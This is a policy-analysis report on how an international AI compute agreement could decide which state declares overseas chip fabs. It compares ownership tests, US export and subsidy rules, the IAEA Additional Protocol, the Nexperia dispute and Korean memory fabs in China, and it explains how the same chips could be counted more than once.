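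A test based on incorporation works only if the agreement applies it to the right company. Chipmakers usually set up a local company for each foreign plant, so applying the test to the operator would nearly always identify the host state. The operator of the Kumamoto plant, JASM, is a Japanese company, and the operator of the Dresden plant, ESMC, is a German one. Applying the test to the ultimate parent company identifies Taiwan in both cases. But it would wrongly assign SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to the Cayman Islands, where it is incorporated, although its headquarters are in Shanghai.

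A headquarters test would place SMIC in China. The test needs to define "headquarters", because a company's registered office, board meetings and senior managers can be in different countries. This problem doesn't arise for the four companies behind the ten plants (TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron), because each has its headquarters in the country where it is incorporated.

An agreement also needs a way to find the top company. The simplest is to follow holdings of 50 per cent or more upwards until nobody holds that much. TSMC has 70 per cent of ESMC, so it would count as the owner of the Dresden plant. This test is easy to check, but it can miss a company that controls another with a smaller holding. SK Square, an investment company in the SK group, is the largest shareholder in SK Hynix but owns only about a fifth of it. The 50 per cent test would make SK Hynix its own top company, while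 a test of actual control would probably continue the chain up into the SK group, though South Korea is the parent state under both tests.

An agreement could use the definition of actual control in the international accounting standard IFRS 10. Under that standard, a company controls another if it has power over the other's most important activities, is exposed to gains or losses from them, and can use its power to affect those gains or losses. TSMC would meet this definition in Kumamoto and Dresden, where it supplies the process technology and runs the fabs. It might not if a shareholders' agreement gave the minority partners a veto over budgets or production plans, and such agreements are usually confidential.

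| Test | Kumamoto | Dresden | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's place of incorporation | Japan | Germany | Usually gives the host state |
| Top company's place of incorporation | Taiwan | Taiwan | Companies can register in tax havens |
| Top company's headquarters | Taiwan | Taiwan | Needs a definition |
| Holder of 50 per cent or more | TSMC, so Taiwan | TSMC, so Taiwan | Misses control through smaller stakes |
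| Actual control | TSMC, so Taiwan | TSMC, so Taiwan | May depend on confidential contracts |
| Shareholders' nationality | No stable answer | No stable answer | Changes as shares trade |

Following the chain of ownership to the top can also assign a plant to an unsuitable state. GlobalFoundries, a contract chipmaker managed from New York state, makes chips for the US military. Mubadala, an investment company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi, holds about 80 per cent of it. An ultimate-parent test would have the United Arab Emirates declare a plant in New York, which the US government would be unlikely to accept. Drafters could stop the chain at the highest company whose main business is making chips. This would assign GlobalFoundries to the United States without changing which state declares any of the ten plants.

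### The ultimate-parent test in US export rules

US export controls already sort chip buyers by ownership. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to any company, wherever it is located, if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5). A Chinese cloud company can't avoid the control by having the chips delivered to a subsidiary in Malaysia.

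Some companies were unsure whether this test was still in force in 2026. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, explains that the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement into a different part of the regulations in January 2025, within a new worldwide licensing system. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the new system. When companies asked whether the older headquarters test still applied, BIS answered that it did. According to Quartz (2026), the underlying issue was whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries like Malaysia had been able to buy high-end processors.

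An AI agreement could have the same problem, because changing one rule can make another that depends on it unclear. The guidance also uses "headquartered" and "ultimate parent company" without defining either. The missing definitions may matter little when the buyer is a subsidiary of a well-known Chinese company, but they matter more when a holding company is in Singapore and its managers are in Shenzhen.

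An interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 applies the test more widely. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop companies getting around the chip controls by renting computing power in third countries. A data centre anywhere now counts as a restricted destination if it provides significant computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another D:5 country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. That is roughly 760 H100s, at about 15,800 units each.

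The test can also exempt companies. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States if certain reports are made. Two neighbouring data centres in Johor, Malaysia, could therefore fall under different rules depending on where their owners are based.

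The rule matters most for chip plants because it makes fabs check who owns their customers. US rules presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless the fab or packaging company can show otherwise. The presumption starts at the 16 and 14 nm processes, according to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a report in South Korea's *Electronic Times*. A fab could previously overcome it with its own checks, or by using a US-approved packaging company that confirmed the chip had fewer transistors than a set limit, normally 30 billion. The 24 approved packagers include Samsung and five other Korean companies.

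Both routes are now closed to chip designers that are in a listed country of concern or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one, and to designers in the five newly added countries. As 이 describes it, the aim is to stop Chinese investors from setting up a front company in South-East Asia, splitting a design into chips below the transistor limit, and having a Korean or Taiwanese fab make them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points to a harsher effect on friendly countries. Designers headquartered in Israel can't obtain "authorized" status, so their chips face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

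TSMC and Samsung thus have a legal reason to record where many of their customers' ultimate parents are based. Those records would help with an AI declaration because they connect orders to companies, not just to internal product codes. The US rules also put the work of tracing ownership on the companies. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that BIS expects exporters to keep records of a data centre's checks on its customers, including checks on direct and indirect ownership or control. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping.

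The BIS rules don't oblige a parent state to declare anything. They regulate the seller and use the buyer's nationality to decide whether the seller needs a licence. They are good evidence that companies can trace ownership when they face penalties for failing to, but not that a parent government can obtain accurate figures from a plant abroad.

### The suspended 50 per cent rule

BIS has also tried a numerical ownership test. Its Entity List names companies that need a licence for US technology, and until 2025 a legally separate subsidiary of a listed company didn't automatically face the same restrictions. In September 2025, BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which extended those restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 per cent owned by listed companies. Holland & Hart's *BIS Expands End-User Controls Through Adoption Of 50 Percent Rule* (2025) explains that the rule counts ownership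 and not control, includes indirect holdings, and adds together the stakes of several listed owners. If one listed company holds 30 per cent of a chipmaker and another holds 25, the chipmaker is covered. The rule doesn't extend a listed company's restrictions to its owners.

BIS based the rule on the one that OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, uses for blocked companies. OFAC's method for indirect holdings would be useful in a treaty. Suppose ESMC set up a packaging company with a partner and kept 60 per cent. Multiplying that by TSMC's 70 per cent share of ESMC gives TSMC 42 per cent, which is below the threshold. OFAC checks whether each link in the chain is at least 50 per cent. By that method, TSMC would own the packaging company and Taiwan would declare its plant. If an agreement didn't specify the method, two governments could reach different answers from the same shareholdings.

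The threshold also has to be chosen carefully, because both partners in an equal joint venture meet a test of "50 per cent or more". This works for BIS, which only has to determine whether a restriction applies, but an ownership rule has to assign the declaration to one state.

Smaller stakes were a problem for BIS as well. Mondaq's *New US Commerce Department Global License Requirements For Transactions Involving Affiliates* (2025) reports that BIS advised caution when ownership was below 50 per cent, particularly where there were shared board members or other signs of control. BIS also told exporters they had an "affirmative duty" to find out who owned the other parties to a deal. An exporter who knew of a listed owner but couldn't establish the percentage had to apply for a licence and explain the failed search. The lists named more than 3,000 entities, and Mondaq estimates that the rule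 probably raised the number covered to tens of thousands. A chip agreement would have far fewer companies to trace.

The Affiliates Rule is not in force. BIS suspended it for a year in November 2025, after trade talks between the United States and China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. The new date matches the extended trade truce, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026). The ultimate-parent test in the chip rules is separate and still applies. Because the reasons for the suspension were diplomatic, it is little evidence of whether the 50 per cent test is workable. But it does show why an AI agreement should put its ownership test in the treaty text rather than leave each party with its own test, which it could suspend.

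### Research "carried out anywhere"

The Model Additional Protocol, a nuclear agreement, comes closer to a duty to declare activity abroad. The IAEA and its member states negotiated it after the Gulf War of 1991, and it gives inspectors more information than the older safeguards agreements do. Under Article 2.a(i), a state must describe certain research on the nuclear fuel cycle "carried out anywhere" and give its location. The article covers research that doesn't involve nuclear material and that the state funds, specifically authorizes or controls, or that somebody does on the state's behalf.

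Under the IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004), the state makes a separate entry for each organisation and each location, including locations in other states, with an address precise enough for inspectors to find the place. In a sample form, the fictional state of Ruritania reports a study of nuclear waste at a research centre in Uratopia because a Ruritanian government agency takes part in it. Entries need only a general description of each project, its aims and the state's connection to it. This is much less information than the production figures an AI agreement would call for.

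The history of the protocol explains why the IAEA wanted to know about such research. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) traces the protocol to Iraq, which had hidden a weapons programme from the IAEA, partly in buildings next to ones that inspectors were visiting. The older agreements limited inspectors essentially to points in declared facilities and gave them little information about anything else. The IAEA's guidelines add a technical reason: engineers can develop a centrifuge to an advanced stage before putting any uranium into it, so a system that tracks nuclear material will miss this work.

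The negotiators may have left the location open because a research project without nuclear material can move easily. A state could pay for one in a friendly country and omit it from a list confined to its own territory. This is an inference, since the Iraqi programme that prompted the reform was inside Iraq. A chip fab is much harder to move, so the argument for "anywhere" is weaker for fabs than for chip design or process research.

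Negotiators set weaker reporting duties for private research than for government research. The second volume of the history, by Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), treats the division between government and private work as one of the constitutional and legal limits on what states could be asked to report. For private research, Article 2.b(i) requires only "every reasonable effort", covers fewer subjects, and applies only to work within the state's own territory. A state therefore has to report research abroad only if the state itself is involved in it.

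A private parent company doesn't create that involvement. The IAEA's examples of involvement are state ownership, funding, administrative control and licensing, and the Taiwanese government doesn't run TSMC. A lawyer could still argue that Taiwan "specifically authorized" the plant's work, because Taiwan reviews large investments abroad and its Investment Commission approved TSMC's plan to put $3.5 billion into the Arizona subsidiary in December 2020. But approving an investment is quite different from authorizing what the plant makes each month.

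An AI agreement that copied the funding test could put the duty to declare on the host state, the reverse of what an ownership rule is meant to do. The United States, Japan and Germany would have to declare the plants in Phoenix, Kumamoto and Dresden because they subsidise them. Drafters who want Taiwan to declare TSMC's foreign fabs would have to write a duty based on corporate control. They could take the word "anywhere" from Article 2.a(i) to cover plants abroad, but the article contains no test for corporate control.

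### What a parent state can enforce abroad

International law generally lets a state regulate its own companies' conduct abroad, but not enforce those rules on foreign soil without the host state's consent. The Permanent Court of International Justice stated this limit on enforcement in the *Lotus* case of 1927. Taiwan could order TSMC's directors in Hsinchu to hand over the Phoenix fab's records and fine the company if they refused, but without US consent it could not send inspectors to Phoenix, search the fab or force an American engineer to answer questions.

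Pressure on head office would often be enough, because TSMC appoints the managers in Phoenix, can replace them, and controls the process technology they depend on. Taiwan can also check some figures at home. When processor wafers from Phoenix arrive in Taiwan for packaging, officials can count them and compare the total with TSMC's report. This check will weaken as TSMC and its partners open packaging plants in Arizona.

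Other parties would have reason to want an independent check, because the figures from head office and the plant would both come from TSMC, which might under-report on its own initiative or because its government wanted it to. That check would still depend on the host for access to the fab. A parent state also has no power over the host's courts, which can side with the local company against its owner.

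In 1965 the US Treasury ordered the Fruehauf Corporation, an American manufacturer, to stop its French subsidiary from supplying trailers bound for China. Fruehauf owned about two-thirds of the subsidiary, but the subsidiary's French directors went to court. The court appointed an administrator to run the company for three months and deliver the trailers, and the US government dropped the matter on the ground that Fruehauf no longer had control. A host state might well tolerate an order to report data, which is less intrusive than an order to break a contract. But the case shows that a majority owner can quickly lose control of a foreign subsidiary if a local court intervenes.

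### Nexperia, 2025–2026

A more recent dispute shows what a parent company loses when it no longer controls its foreign plant. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands, makes simple chips that carmakers use in huge numbers. It fabricates wafers in Hamburg and Manchester, and finishes around 70 per cent of its products in China, mostly at a packaging and testing plant in Dongguan. Nexperia's owner is Wingtech, a Chinese company that the United States put on its Entity List in December 2024. The Affiliates Rule would have extended the list's restrictions to Nexperia.

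On 30 September 2025, a day after BIS released that rule, the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law to take the power to block decisions at Nexperia. He cited serious governance shortcomings and the risk that Europe would lose technology and capacity. In the following week, at the request of Nexperia's own managers, the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who had founded Wingtech. It also put a court-appointed administrator in charge of almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia. China's commerce ministry responded on 4 October by barring Nexperia's Chinese unit from exporting certain products.

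The Chinese unit then told its staff to follow instructions from local management. Headquarters warned customers that it could no longer guarantee the authenticity or quality of products delivered from the Chinese plant on or after 13 October. Late that month, headquarters stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, saying the unit hadn't paid under the agreed terms. The unit said it had stock to continue with and was qualifying other wafer suppliers.

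If the Netherlands had owed an international body a quarterly declaration for Dongguan, headquarters in Nijmegen could still have given the address, the equipment it had installed and the number of wafers it had sent. Until the plant found other suppliers, the wafer count would also have set an upper limit on output, because a packaging plant can't finish more dies than it receives. But headquarters could not reliably say what was leaving the plant or who was buying it. China, as the host, could have found out by sending an official to the factory.

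The tests of nationality also disagree in this dispute. Nexperia is Dutch by incorporation and headquarters but Chinese by the 50 per cent and ultimate-parent tests, under which China would have to declare the Hamburg and Manchester fabs too. The test of actual control gives a different answer for each site, because the administrator in the Netherlands held the votes while the managers in Dongguan ran the plant. These conditions are rare and arose because two governments intervened. But an AI agreement would be most likely to face such a split during a serious quarrel between its parties, when accurate declarations would matter most.

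Tensions eased in November 2025, when China began to allow exports for civilian use and the Dutch minister suspended his order. But in February 2026, the Enterprise Chamber ordered a formal investigation into Nexperia's management, and kept Zhang suspended and the shares under administration in the meantime. The ruling did not restore the Nijmegen head office's control over the Dongguan plant. An ownership rule would need to cover such cases, at least by requiring the parent state to tell the international body as soon as its company loses access to a plant's records.

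## Korean memory fabs in China: three governments with a claim to the data

In the Nexperia dispute, the host and parent states fought over one company. Samsung's and SK Hynix's memory fabs in China also involve a third government. China hosts the plants in Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian, South Korea is the parent state, and the United States controls exports of much of the equipment the plants use. An AI agreement might not cover ordinary memory. If it did, these would be the hardest of the ten plants to declare, because the three governments have different records and none has much reason to share theirs.

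The plants account for a large share of their owners' memory output. Blocks and Files' *US clamps down on Samsung, SK hynix fabs in China* (2025) reports that Wuxi makes about 40 per cent of SK Hynix's DRAM and that Dalian has around a fifth of its NAND capacity. A 2023 news item, Autoparus' *Южнокорейские фирмы получили бессрочное разрешение на поставки чипов из США в Китай*, reports that Xi'an makes about 40 per cent of Samsung's NAND. It also gives 40 per cent for Wuxi and 20 per cent for Dalian. Since these match the 2025 figures, the numbers are probably round estimates that journalists repeat rather than fresh counts.

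### From standing permission to annual licences

In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China. BIS gave Samsung and SK Hynix a waiver so that their Chinese fabs could keep running. A year later, after working closely with the South Korean government, BIS extended the permission by expanding the companies' status as "validated end-users" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025).

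A validated end-user is a company that US officials have vetted in advance. Its suppliers can ship approved items to named sites without a licence for each shipment. The companies' status had no end date, but the Bureau of Industry and Security could revoke it. The bureau's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed all three plants from the list, effective 31 December 2025.

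That rule still listed the Dalian plant under Intel's name, although SK Hynix had completed its purchase in the spring. The Chinese company register didn't show the plant's new name until 1 September, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel’s old NAND plant in China*. A declaration based on either government's files that August would have named Intel as the operator.

BIS expected the change to bring 1,000 more licence applications a year, each taking about half an hour. In September 2025, US officials reportedly offered Seoul a simpler arrangement, in which each company would apply once a year, listing the types and quantities of equipment, parts and materials it needed. The US granted annual licences for 2026, Techzine reports. They allow certain equipment up to set quantities, but not equipment for expanding capacity or upgrading technology, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix faces dilemma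 between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (2026).

Even so, both companies are upgrading their Chinese fabs to make more advanced memory. Kommersant's *Samsung и SK Hynix модернизируют свои китайские заводы по выпуску продвинутых чипов* (2026) relays this from Reuters, along with Samsung's statement that it is working closely with Washington. *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) describes higher equipment spending at the flash plants through 2027. The department may tolerate some upgrades, or the companies may be using tools that need no US licence. It is hard to tell because the licences are confidential.

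In early November 2026, SK Hynix and the department were still negotiating the 2027 licence for equipment to maintain the Dalian fab, less than two months before the existing licence was due to expire.

### What the companies must tell Washington

The validated end-user rules, which applied to the three plants until the end of 2025, show most fully what the US government asked for. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's list, a request for the status had to include:

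- the company's names, contact details and addresses in China
- its structure, ownership, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and any relationship with a government or military
- each item it wanted to receive, with its export control number, technical parameters and intended use
- the address where it would use the items, and any place it planned to send them on to
- an account of how its record-keeping would meet the rules
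- a signed promise to follow the rules and to allow on-site reviews by US officials.

After that, the company had to report any material change promptly. Firms that shipped items to the plant from third countries had to report the quantity, value and control number of those items by 15 February each year. The Bureau of Industry and Security could review the records of everyone involved, at the plant if necessary.

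The list leaves out wafer starts, output and customers. BIS could request more information while it considered an application, but the rules did not require a plant to keep reporting its production. The US government could therefore know which etching machines had been shipped to Wuxi but not how many wafers they had processed.

An ordinary licence application gives similar information about a single purchase: the item, quantity, price, end-user and purpose. But to show that a new tool will replace a worn-out one and not add capacity, a company presumably has to describe what the plant already has. The annual licences have therefore probably increased what the US government knows about the three fabs.

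### The dispute over Dalian

Solidigm, SK Hynix's American subsidiary, gets all its flash memory from Dalian. Solidigm is considering two new plants in Marcy, New York, which would cost about $45 billion and perhaps $100 billion over time, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). To help pay for them, it wants to make more flash in Dalian first. SK Hynix built a cleanroom called Mod B there in 2023 and left it partly empty when the memory market slumped. The empty space has become valuable because flash prices have since increased sevenfold, according to an analyst in The Standard's *SK Hynix conditions new US factory on more US chip equipment exports*.

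Solidigm's executives met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times between late August and early November 2026. The officials seemed eager for a solution at first, and the company worked with them to revise its licence applications, according to TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026). But in late October, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler maintained that the United States would not allow more American tools for upgrades or expansion in China. The department had not formally refused the licence. The Treasury would also have to waive its restrictions on outbound investment, and its officials were waiting for Commerce's decision.

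Solidigm was short of time because only projects that begin construction before 31 December 2026 qualify for a 35 per cent US tax credit. On 23 October, SK Hynix suspended a review of whether to list Solidigm on the stock market. Six days later, it said it had made no final decision on expanding the subsidiary's production.

SK Hynix argues that putting tools into an existing cleanroom adds no capacity and so isn't an expansion, but the department appears to disagree. An AI agreement would also have to define capacity. If capacity means what a building could hold, Dalian's already includes Mod B. If it means what the installed tools can process, Dalian's will increase when the new tools arrive. The first definition helps SK Hynix when it wants a licence, but the second would help it under a cap on capacity. A declaration should probably give both figures.

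### Limits that come with US subsidies

Washington also has influence over the two companies through its subsidies. Samsung has an award of about $4.7 billion for its plants in Texas, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). SK Hynix has one of up to $458 million for Indiana, according to The Star's *US finalizes up to $6.75 billion in chips awards* (2024). For ten years from the award, the recipient and its affiliates may not "materially" expand chipmaking in China. US tax law defines affiliates, generally by ownership of at least 80 per cent, and the subsidy rules include foreign companies. All three Chinese plants are wholly owned, so the limit should apply to them.

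The Federal Register's *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023) defines a material expansion as any new plant, or an increase of more than 5 per cent in an existing plant's capacity through a new cleanroom, production line or other space. The company and the US Department of Commerce record the starting capacity in the award agreement, measured for a fab in wafer starts per year. A plant with a recorded capacity of 1.2 million wafers a year could add space for another 60,000, at once or in stages, without making a material expansion.

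Older "legacy" chips are exempt in some cases, but few of these fabs' products qualify. The main rule, also in the Federal Register, defines legacy flash as having fewer than 128 layers. Blocks and Files puts Dalian's flash at 192 layers and Xi'an's at 128 to 286. Legacy DRAM has a half-pitch (half the spacing of its repeating lines) above 18 nm, so most of what Wuxi makes probably doesn't qualify.

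The rule does allow a company to upgrade a plant if its overall capacity stays the same and export controls permit it. Because the rule measures capacity in wafers, an upgrade can add a great deal of memory. A wafer of 286-layer flash holds very roughly twice as much data as a 128-layer one. An AI agreement that measured memory plants only in wafers would not capture that growth.

SK Hynix's argument about Mod B might not work under the subsidy rule, which counts a new production line as well as a new cleanroom. The outcome depends largely on the starting capacity figure. The department may record the planned capacity of a plant that is still installing equipment, and if it did so for Mod B, filling the space would not exceed the limit. The figure isn't public, and it isn't clear whose agreement recorded the plant, because Intel also had a CHIPS award and was still a shareholder in the Dalian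 company when SK Hynix's award became final in December 2024.

A company must notify the department of planned expansions even if it believes an exception applies. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, its chief executive or an equivalent officer must certify the notice, which must state the owners, the location, the types of chip, and the current and planned process and capacity. The department then has 90 days for a first decision, not counting time spent waiting for information, and can recover the whole award if the company goes ahead with a prohibited expansion. For SK Hynix, the award would be about 1 per cent of the planned investment in New York, so the export licence is probably the stronger restraint.

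The US government's agreements with two Korean companies probably give it a starting figure for the annual wafer capacity of the companies' fabs in China. This figure would help most with a declaration, and the equipment licences don't provide it. However, it describes the plant on the date of the agreement, and the government gets a new figure only when a company plans to expand.

### What Chinese law lets a plant send abroad

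China can restrict what fabs on its territory report to any foreign government. Its Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, bars organisations in China from giving data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without official approval. In serious cases the authorities can fine a company up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and suspend its business. Under similar rules from China's industry ministry, in force since 2023, companies need approval to give industrial data to foreign agencies that enforce industrial regulations. A Korean authority that collected declarations and punished false ones could well count as such an agency.

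Ordinary business reporting is much freer. Since March 2024, companies have been able to send manufacturing and sales data abroad without a security review, unless it contains personal information or "important data". They can assume their data isn't in the "important" category until the authorities notify them or publish a list that includes it. So managers in Xi'an can presumably send wafer counts to Samsung's headquarters in Suwon. But China could classify memory fab output as important data, and the figures would then need a government security assessment before they left the country.

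State secrets are a more serious risk for the staff. A Korean-owned flash fab probably holds few state secrets, but Chinese authorities decide what counts as one. Since July 2023, China's counter-espionage law has also covered other data that concerns national security and interests. In December 2023, Chinese authorities detained a South Korean engineer who had worked for the Chinese memory maker CXMT, reportedly on suspicion of passing chip information to South Korea. A plant manager in Wuxi would have this case in mind if head office asked for figures to give to the Korean government.

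If South Korea had to declare the three fabs, the outcome would depend on whether China had agreed to the reporting. The Data Security Law and the ministry's rules both provide for requests under treaties that China has joined, so an AI agreement could authorise the transfer, preferably with a clause that names the figures. Without China's consent, South Korea could still order Samsung's head office to hand over the copies it held in Suwon. China could respond by punishing the subsidiary or stopping the next month's figures. If the figures stopped, South Korea would have to estimate output from the company's accounts and say that it had done so.

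China and the United States have already settled one dispute of this kind. Under a 2020 US law, Chinese companies could be removed from American stock exchanges if US inspectors could not examine their auditors' working papers, which Chinese law barred the auditors from handing over without approval. In August 2022, the two governments agreed on access for the inspectors, who worked in Hong Kong. That December, the US audit regulator announced that it had complete access for the first time. The agreement followed more than a decade of obstruction and a severe financial threat that South Korea could hardly make on its own. But the method might suit chip fabs, because inspectors could read sensitive records, without taking copies away, in a place that China accepted.

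### What each government knows about the same fab

The table compares what China and South Korea could obtain through their legal powers with what the United States already collects.

| Information | China, as host | South Korea, as parent state | United States, as equipment supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed tools | All, from site visits and import records | All, from head office's records | Tools under US controls |
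| Capacity | From the plant | From head office | Probably a starting figure from subsidy agreements, plus planned expansions |
| Monthly output | From the plant | From head office | No regular report |
| Customers | Buyers in China; customs filings for exports | Order book at head office | No regular report |
| Process technology | What inspectors can see at the plant | Head office, and reviews of technology exports | Partly, from the types of tool |

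South Korea has the best access to the order book, as long as the plants keep sending data and its own secrecy law lets it share the information. China can check whether the figures match what is in the plants. The United States can do neither, but its records would be the hardest for China or the companies to alter, because American suppliers and the US government hold them outside China and South Korea.

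### Using US records to check a Chinese declaration

If China declared the Xi'an fab, inspectors could compare the capacity it gave with the tools that the United States had licensed. For one step in the process, a rough estimate is

wafers per month = tools × wafers per hour × working hours per month ÷ passes per wafer

Suppose the plant had 30 etching machines for a certain step. If each handled 10 wafers an hour for 600 hours a month, and every wafer went through twice, the step could process 90,000 wafers a month. A declared capacity of 50,000 would look low. There could be an innocent reason, such as idle tools or a shortage of some other machine, but inspectors would know what to ask about. Orders for spare parts would also help them check the declaration, since many parts wear out in proportion to use.

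The comparison is much weaker at catching the opposite error. If the plant had also bought Chinese etching machines, it could process more than 90,000 wafers and the US files would not show it. *Chips War update*, a newsletter by kdwalmsley that relays a Reuters report, describes Samsung and SK Hynix evaluating tools from AMEC, a Shanghai equipment maker, in case US controls tighten. Both companies said they had not tested the tools in their Chinese factories. Still, each US licence refusal gives them another reason to buy equipment that Washington cannot track.

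The US records would also cover Chinese-owned fabs poorly. YMTC, China's main flash memory maker, became the world's third largest in the second quarter of 2026, according to a market researcher's figures in The Standard. It is under US export restrictions and increasingly uses Chinese tools. Inspectors would probably worry more about plants like YMTC's than about Samsung's, but the US records have less recent information on them.

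China would object, with some grounds, that the United States collects these records to limit Chinese chipmaking. US officials decide what counts as an expansion, and they are now bargaining over Dalian while seeking a factory in New York. Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, notes that China's state-run *Global Times* has already used the dispute to urge Korean chipmakers to resist US pressure. An official who wanted to justify a refusal could also favour a high estimate of a Chinese plant's capacity. The estimate would be a good reason to inspect the plant but shouldn't replace the declared figure.

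Sharing the records would also be difficult because US export licences are normally confidential. In November 2026, the chair of a House of Representatives committee used a legal power to publish approvals for nearly 879,000 AI chips for Chinese companies, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. The approvals did not show how many of the chips had reached China. An inspector tracking tools would have the same problem and would need delivery records as well as licences.

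An agreement could avoid some of these problems by requiring every state that exports chipmaking equipment to report its shipments directly to the international body. Under the nuclear Additional Protocol, states already report exports of specified equipment every quarter, giving each item's identity, quantity, date and intended location, and the IAEA can ask the importing state to confirm the details. For chip fabs, the Netherlands would report ASML's lithography machines, Japan would report Tokyo Electron's tools, and the United States would report those of Lam Research and Applied Materials. No single government's trade policy would then determine what the body learned. But export reports alone would miss the machines that AMEC sells within China, so the agreement would have to cover domestic deliveries too.

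## How the same plant or chip comes to be counted twice

An international inspectorate can easily overcount capacity or output when several governments hold figures for the same plants. It could mistake two states' declarations of one plant for two plants. It could add a company's worldwide total to national totals that already include that company's plants. Or it could count one chip several times because successive steps in making it take place in different states.

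Two declarations of one plant do no harm if the inspectorate matches them, keeps one figure and uses the other as a check. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, China and Japan must both declare the chemical munitions that Japan's army abandoned in China during the Second World War. In its report on 2024, the OPCW (2025), which administers the convention, puts China's declaration at 153,677 items and Japan's at 153,665. Both declarations cover the same munitions, so adding the figures would count them twice. The two governments cooperate on recovering the weapons, so their figures aren't independent, but the gap of only 12 items shows that a host state and the state that abandoned the weapons can keep matching lists.

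A company's worldwide total is harder to handle because it may not show which plants it covers. Suppose TSMC could start 100,000 wafers a month, 90,000 of them in Taiwan and 10,000 abroad. Taiwan and the other host states would declare 100,000 between them. If Taiwan also filed TSMC's group total, the declared capacity would add up to 200,000. The inspectorate could not safely subtract the overlap without knowing, for example, whether the group total included joint ventures. If TSMC broke the total down by site, the inspectorate could match each site with a host's declaration.

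Even under a purely territorial rule, a chip can be counted at successive production steps. One state correctly declares the dies its fab makes, and another correctly declares the packages that contain them. A search for duplicate plants does not reveal the double count, because each plant is declared only once.

### From 1,000 wafers to 30,000 accelerators

The figures in this example are hypothetical. TSMC Arizona makes 1,000 wafers of AI processors with 60 good dies each, and sends the 60,000 dies to Taiwan for packaging. Each accelerator takes two of them, as in Nvidia's Blackwell design, which combines two processor dies with eight stacks of HBM, according to I-Connect007. If packaging ruins none, the true output is 30,000 accelerators. (Sixty good dies is a generous figure, since a wafer has room for only about 63 dies the size of the H100's.)

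| Item | Filing state | Figure in the filing | Equivalent in accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good dies from Phoenix | United States, as host | 60,000 | 30,000 |
| The same dies, from TSMC's records | Taiwan, as parent state | 60,000 | 30,000 |
| Finished packages | Taiwan, as host of the packaging plant | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Sum | | 150,000 | 90,000 |

An inspectorate that added the filings together would report 150,000 chips, five times the true number of accelerators. Converting dies into accelerators first would bring the sum down to 90,000, still three times the true number. If the inspectorate noticed that two of the filings described the same Phoenix plant, it would drop one and get 60,000. It would reach the true number, 30,000, only if it also learned that Taiwan's packages contained the Phoenix dies.

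The size of the error depends on where the plants are, so the inspectorate couldn't fix it by dividing every total by five. If TSMC made the same wafers in Taiwan, Taiwan would be both host and parent state and would presumably file the dies once. The raw sum would then be 90,000, and it would be two-thirds larger if the wafers came from Arizona.

The error could make a cap either too loose or too strict. If the governing council took 150,000 as last year's output and froze production at that level, it would allow five times as many accelerators as the world had been making. If it set a cap of 50,000 and compared it with the inflated sum, it would accuse states of a violation when they had made only 30,000.

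### Where Arizona's wafers go in late 2026

The route in the example is the one chips take for now. Saleem (2026), citing Taiwan's *Commercial Times*, reported in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* that TSMC made some of Nvidia's first GB300 processors in Arizona in July 2026 but still had to send them to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging. James (2026), in *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*, also wrote that month that the crucial packaging steps for Blackwell took place offshore.

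The Vanguard USA's *GlobalFoundries lands $2B TSMC interposer deal in New York*, published in October 2026, gives 2028 as the expected opening date for a packaging plant in the United States owned by the American company Amkor, and 2029 for TSMC's own. Once they open, the United States could declare both the dies and the finished packages. It would have all the records it needed to avoid counting them twice, but its national total would still be wrong if an official added the two counts together.

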